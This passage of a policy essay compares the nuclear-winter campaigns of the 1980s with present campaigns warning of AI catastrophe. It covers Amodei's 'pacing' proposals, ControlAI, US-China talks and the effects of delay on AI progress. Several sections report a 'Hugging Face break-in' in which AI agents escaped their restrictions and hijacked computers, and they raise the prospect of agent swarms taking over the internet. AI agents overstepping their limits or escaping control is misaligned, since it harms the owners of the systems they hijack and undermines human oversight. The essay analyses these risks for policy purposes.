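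Researchers outside the companies also have interests. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* puts funding for research on existential risks from AI at several billion dollars and names Anthropic as one of the funders of the part on nuclear war. The *AI 2027* team included an early investor in Anthropic. As with Sagan and Singer, these interests are a reason to check the assumptions, but they don't show which assumptions are wrong.

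Sagan argued that a nuclear attacker would freeze along with its victims, and a company that lost control of a powerful AI system would probably suffer with everyone else too. But a government gains nothing from a nuclear winter and can avoid one by not launching its weapons, whereas an AI company earns money by building and using its systems. Each new model may also bring the medical and scientific advances that Chan and colleagues hope for. Chan and colleagues also fear that an intelligence explosion could give a single company or state decisive power over the rest. That prospect would give a company a reason to go faster if it expected to keep control of its AI.

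### More like nuclear winter than nuclear war

In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack replied in *Today's AI Threat*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in February 2024. They thought the comparison with nuclear war was misleading because it suggests a single sudden blow. They wrote that such all-or-nothing thinking had made the nuclear arms race more dangerous.

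Some writers have compared the risks of AI to nuclear winter, in which most of the harm would arrive indirectly, as damage to one global system spread to others in ways that are hard to predict. They saw AI already disrupting society in this way, through disinformation, polarisation and synthetic media that weaken people's shared sense of reality. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) draws a related distinction between a sudden catastrophe and one that builds up through many smaller disruptions.

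The comparison fits gradual harm well and has the advantage of starting from effects that people can already study. It fits the 2026 warning less well, because Chan and colleagues fear that years of progress could happen within months and that a system could escape permanently. That is closer to the sudden event that Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack wanted people to stop imagining. Nuclear winter also has a sudden cause, unlike disinformation and polarisation, which build up gradually.

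Sceptics' more basic objection is that any comparison with nuclear winter treats speculation as if it were physics. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has called *AI 2027* a work of fiction, and LeCun's remark about wild guesses applies to every estimate of the danger. Neither was discussing nuclear winter, but the objection follows from what they said. TTAPS could be badly wrong about how much smoke a war would produce, but nobody doubted that soot absorbs sunlight. No finding about AI that points towards catastrophe is as secure as that.

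This objection is strong against the later steps of the chain but weaker against the first two, where there are now measurements of capability and a real case of agents escaping their restrictions. The lack of a theory is also no evidence of safety, because without one sceptics can't calculate that the danger is small either.

Beard and Bronson (2023), in *A Brief History of Existential Risk*, argue that some speculation and modelling is justified because waiting to observe a global catastrophe would do too much harm. They praise the nuclear winter research as an example. But they write that nobody can give precise answers about the size or timing of such risks, and that public demand for precision has encouraged some people to make claims that later proved wrong. Forecasts of the year superintelligence will arrive are open to the same criticism.

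## What the case teaches campaigns about AI catastrophe

The best-known public warning about AI contains no precise claims. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a single sentence signed by hundreds of researchers and executives. The signatories said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, but they gave no probability or date and proposed no law. Later campaigns have asked for specific laws, which makes their evidence easier to attack.

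### From one sentence to draft laws

ControlAI, a campaign group that works mainly with legislators, wants governments to prevent the development of superintelligence. An undated, possibly old tally on its website lists more than 100 lawmakers briefed, more than 60 British parliamentarians in support and a draft bill presented to the prime minister's office. Its supporters had also sent lawmakers 50,000 messages. These figures show how active the group is, but not whether it has changed any policy.

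The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July 2026. That September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, adopted the phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026). By "pacing" he meant that companies should keep training models, but slowly enough for safety work to keep up. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators with the same access as employees, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first.

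Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He compared such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, suggested five principles for an American law. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarises them:

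- Companies assess the risks before they start training a leading model or using it internally, as well as before release, and they publish serious incidents.
- Government or licensed testers examine the models, and the authorities can block dangerous ones.
- Independent evaluators work inside the companies.
- Companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor.
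- The authorities can stop the training or use of a model whose safeguards don't match its abilities.

Amodei still rejected a pause, but Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model from November to January. Within hours, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people an AI system may become, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that a bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would go further and ban superintelligence permanently.

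### The official response

In September 2026 President Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which no court can enforce. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Chinese President Xi Jinping asked for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Frudd's *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (2026) quotes Trump as accepting "reasonable" regulation after the summit, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value".

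The U.S. and Chinese governments had already agreed in September to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from both. In Shenzhen they added that humans should take part in any military decision that AI makes, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also said that American companies needed to keep their lead.

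The American position resembles Weinberger's in 1985. He accepted that a nuclear winter was possible and kept the existing strategy.

### Finish the outside review before the publicity

The history of nuclear winter suggests six lessons for these campaigns. The first comes from the autumn of 1983, when *Parade* published the conclusions almost eight weeks before the paper appeared in *Science*. Critics could object to this without understanding the science of smoke, and Seitz was still objecting in 1986.

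Sagan's defenders can answer that the delay did little harm to the science. In March 1984, after the paper had come out, Maddox complained that the group still hadn't published the detailed discussion of its assumptions, so an earlier paper would not have satisfied him. If they are right, then before campaigners seek publicity, they need to get a paper accepted and publish enough of the working for a hostile expert to check it.

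Amodei's September essay partly meets this standard. He based his argument on the Hugging Face break-in, which METR had investigated and described in a public report in August. But he also described a personal worry that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Before other campaigners repeat this as a finding, outside researchers could test parts of it, such as how long agents can keep control of hijacked computers while defenders try to remove them.

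### Give the range and name the weakest step

The share of burned material that turns into smoke was the least certain input in the TTAPS calculation, but *Parade* mostly told its readers about the predicted temperatures. When scientists later argued about the smoke, outsiders thought the whole theory was failing.

The TTAPS paper stated its uncertainties, but journalists still preferred the coldest scenarios. This suggests that including a range in a technical paper does little to prevent selective coverage. Campaigners have to put the range in the headline or the first minute of a briefing.

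ControlAI says on its website that no method exists to control AI systems smarter than people, and that the consequences "would be catastrophic" if companies built them. The weakest step in that argument is concluding that catastrophe is certain because there is no proven method of control. There is some evidence that AI systems can escape their developers' restrictions, but much less evidence that they could then do enormous harm or that governments would fail to stop them. ControlAI could say this in its briefings and explain how much experts disagree.

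A busy lawmaker may treat any admission of doubt as a reason to wait, and Weinberger's report shows that this can happen. But a lawmaker who first hears about the weak step from an opponent may stop trusting the rest of the group's briefing.

### Say whether the worst case is possible or likely

The results published in 1983 supported only the claim that catastrophe was possible, but Ehrlich presented it as certain. When Thompson and Schneider rejected the most extreme outcomes in 1986, many people concluded that the danger was gone.

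Clearer wording might not have prevented this. Thompson and Schneider explained that a milder cooling could still cause mass starvation, but the public largely missed it. Even so, Ehrlich's certainty made him easy to criticize.

The 2023 statement refers to a "risk" of extinction without saying how large it is. A researcher who puts the risk at 1 percent and one who puts it at 50 percent could both sign, which helped attract many signatures. But a government cannot tell from the statement how much it should be willing to give up to reduce the risk.

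ControlAI's website says that superintelligence "could" lead to extinction, that humanity "risks losing control", and that the consequences "would" be catastrophic. The first claim needs only a plausible mechanism, but the last needs evidence that every safeguard will fail. ControlAI can argue for a ban on the grounds that extinction is possible, so the stronger claim mainly gives its opponents something to refute.

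An earlier nuclear warning was more careful. In a 1955 manifesto quoted by Beard and Bronson, Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other scientists wrote that "no one knows" how widely radioactive particles would spread, and that a war with hydrogen bombs "might possibly" end the human race. The scientists admitted their uncertainty in the warning itself, and the manifesto still led to the Pugwash conferences, which helped to prepare the 1963 test ban.

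### Ask for measures that make sense across the range

Sagan based his target for smaller arsenals on a threshold, and as scientists came to doubt the threshold, the target lost much of its authority. But a better scientific basis might not have saved it, because the argument over deep cuts was also about deterrence and cheating, which no one could settle with a climate model.

The case for some measures did not depend on the threshold. Scouras and colleagues consider four courses for governments: keep things as they are, do more research, take limited precautions against the effects, or remove the danger. They recommend a sustained research programme and renewed attention to nuclear winter in policy, both of which would be sensible whether Robock's group or the Los Alamos group is right.

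Several of Amodei's principles would also be useful even if no AI system ever escapes human control. Outside testing and incident reports would help against hackers and terrorists who misuse AI. The waiting period is more controversial because it deliberately slows progress.

How much companies lose by waiting depends on the speed of progress, as an illustrative calculation shows. The fast case uses the average values in Chan and colleagues' model of software progress, and the slow case uses the lowest value of r from the earlier table, at which progress slows down. Suppose each doubling of software quality counts as a new generation of model and companies wait the full period every time.

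| Wait per generation | Last doubling, fast case | Nine doublings, fast case | Nine doublings, slow case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 weeks | 17 months | 8.1 years |
| 14 days | 4 weeks | 21 months | 8.4 years |
| 60 days | 11 weeks | 35 months | 9.6 years |
| 90 days | 15 weeks | 44 months | 10.3 years |

A 90-day wait makes the fast case more than two and a half times as long, but adds only about a quarter to the slow one. It therefore slows progress least when an intelligence explosion is not happening. The table overstates the delay, since companies could keep improving their software with older models during the wait. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait, which would make much less difference.

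A permanent ban is harder to judge. If superintelligence is far away, a ban would do little harm, and if it is near and uncontrollable, a ban could prevent a catastrophe. But if it is near and people could control it, a ban would do serious harm, because they would lose its benefits. Supporters of a ban therefore need to argue that this third case is unlikely or that its benefits don't justify risking a catastrophe.

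Amodei's main objection to a pause is that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American work. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy. This weakens the objection to a moderate slowdown but has little bearing on a permanent ban, which would give China time to catch up by itself.

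Any limit on pace also needs something to measure. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, reports that Jakub Pachocki has suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Sagan similarly had reason to use warheads as a measure, since they were easier to count than burning cities. But the number of warheads was a poor guide to how much smoke a war would produce, and perplexity may not reliably show what a model can do or whether people can control it.

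### Get the result checked by people with other interests

The Soviet scientists at the 1983 conference had taken their smoke estimates from Western papers, so they were not the ideal witnesses they seemed to be. Scouras and colleagues count eleven comprehensive studies in the eight years after TTAPS, by more than 25 researchers in the United States, the Soviet Union, Germany and Australia. Many of these researchers started from an assumed amount of smoke, so their work did not test the most doubtful part of the calculation.

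One could draw the opposite lesson, that campaigners should keep their distance from rival states. Moscow's propaganda let Weinberger dismiss Soviet research as an echo of American work. Livermore's support was harder to dismiss because a weapons laboratory had no obvious reason to exaggerate the danger.

Amodei's third step would need checks of this kind. Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. American and Chinese evaluators could start by running the same tests on the same openly available models and publishing their results separately. Neither side would have to reveal a secret system. In the 1980s, the Soviet side did not take up a similar proposal for climate models.

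Politics could get in the way again. Bessent calls Chinese models "dangerous", so American officials might treat a Chinese warning as propaganda. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) says new American limits on chip exports could strain relations. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told reporters that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely" in the foreseeable future, but shared tests would not need one.

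### Connect the projection to harm that has already happened

The humanitarian campaign against nuclear weapons presented famine projections alongside survivors' testimony, and 122 states voted for a ban treaty. The survivors may have done most of the persuading. Even if so, the testimony and the projections belonged together, because the survivors had suffered from the same kind of weapon the scientists were modelling.

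AI campaigners have no equally good match. In 2024 ControlAI campaigned to ban deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, recordings or videos of people. It won the support of 64 British legislators and a coalition of organisations, most of them outside the field of AI risk. Deepfakes have real victims, but they are not evidence that a superintelligent system would escape human control, so a legislator could support the ban and still reject the warning about extinction.

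The Hugging Face break-in is much closer to the feared event. Amodei argues that a swarm with similar aims and greater abilities could have caused catastrophic damage, but he concedes that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Campaigners can use the break-in to show that agents sometimes ignore their limits. Because Sagan was wrong about the Kuwait oil fires, they should also explain how a larger incident might differ.

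### Standing assessments and the reviews of the 1980s

The National Research Council reviewed nuclear winter in 1984, and SCOPE reviewed it in 1986. When Thompson and Schneider published their milder results a few months after SCOPE's report, no international body was responsible for telling governments what had changed, so newspapers and rival scientists told them instead.

AI has two standing assessments. At a summit in Britain in November 2023, governments agreed to set up the *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio chairs. About 100 experts contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025, and some 30 countries, including the United States and China, nominated advisers. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members are supposed to report every year without recommending particular policies.

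These bodies report regularly, so they can correct an earlier finding before a campaigner or a critic turns the correction into a scandal. But AI can change a lot between annual reports. If the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete doubles every three months, it grows sixteenfold in a year.

The assessments are not fully independent of the campaigns either. Bengio signed the 2023 statement and co-wrote the 2026 paper on an intelligence explosion. Muench and colleagues' caution about the overlapping expert panels of the 1980s applies here too. The two bodies also cannot make companies hand over data.

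### How far one case can be trusted

A single campaign can suggest lessons but can't prove them, because nobody can test how a better campaign would have fared in the 1980s. Scouras and colleagues name the end of the Cold War as the main reason interest in nuclear winter faded. If they are right, more careful scientists would have kept their credibility and still lost their audience. The end of the Cold War is probably not the whole explanation, though.

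Success is also hard to define. Beard and Bronson recall that President Kennedy expected perhaps 25 countries to have nuclear weapons by the end of the 1970s, but only ten have ever built them. Policies to stop their spread probably explain part of the difference. A warning that leads to action can look exaggerated afterwards, and the same could happen to forecasts about AI.

A cautious campaign can fail to get attention. Russell helped to found a second British protest group, the Committee of 100, because he thought the press was getting used to the peaceful Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament. The new group broke the law to get attention. By the same reasoning, far fewer people might have listened to Sagan if he had given them a range of temperatures and a list of uncertainties.

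There is a good case that Sagan was right to go public early. Pentagon specialists had overlooked the soot from burning cities, NASA managers were nervous about the study, and new American missiles were about to arrive in Europe. After the publicity, Congress demanded reports and government agencies paid for better models. Most later studies supported the central claim that smoke from a large nuclear war could severely cool the land. Beard and Bronson also recommend modelling extreme scenarios and making the findings public.

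This is a strong argument for publicity, but a weaker one for seeking it before the paper was published. A House subcommittee had held a hearing on Crutzen and Birks's work in 1982 without a publicity campaign, and the National Academy study was under way before Sagan's *Parade* article appeared. His message would probably have been just as powerful in January 1984, after the paper was published. He also didn't need the claim about extinction, because the prospect of billions of people starving was frightening enough.

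Waiting for journal review could be more dangerous with AI, because it often takes months and the models may have changed by then. But outside review can be faster. METR published its account of the Hugging Face break-in about six weeks after the event.

### When the companies give the warning

Unlike the TTAPS scientists, who did not make or sell nuclear weapons, Anthropic builds the systems it warns about, and its interests are unusually hard to separate from its message. UA.News reports that Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November after raising $81.3 billion. Amodei published his second essay 11 days later.

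The essay also worked as an advertisement, whether or not he intended it. He wrote that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own and that its AI model, Claude, had sped up the work. Shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell that day, according to Mynavi News.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence to set a good example, and that this encourages other companies to race too. Amodei thinks a leading company can do more to raise safety standards, but accepts that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He argues that Anthropic's record supports the strategy overall.

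Unlike Sagan, Amodei can act on his warning. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others. A delay sets the company back, so it is better evidence of sincerity than an essay. But the setback is limited, because smaller research projects continue and the company has promised to wait only about six weeks. Amodei has said that Anthropic will wait longer if its safeguards are not good enough by January. Outsiders may learn when the training starts, but they will need the embedded evaluators to tell them whether the safeguards were ready.
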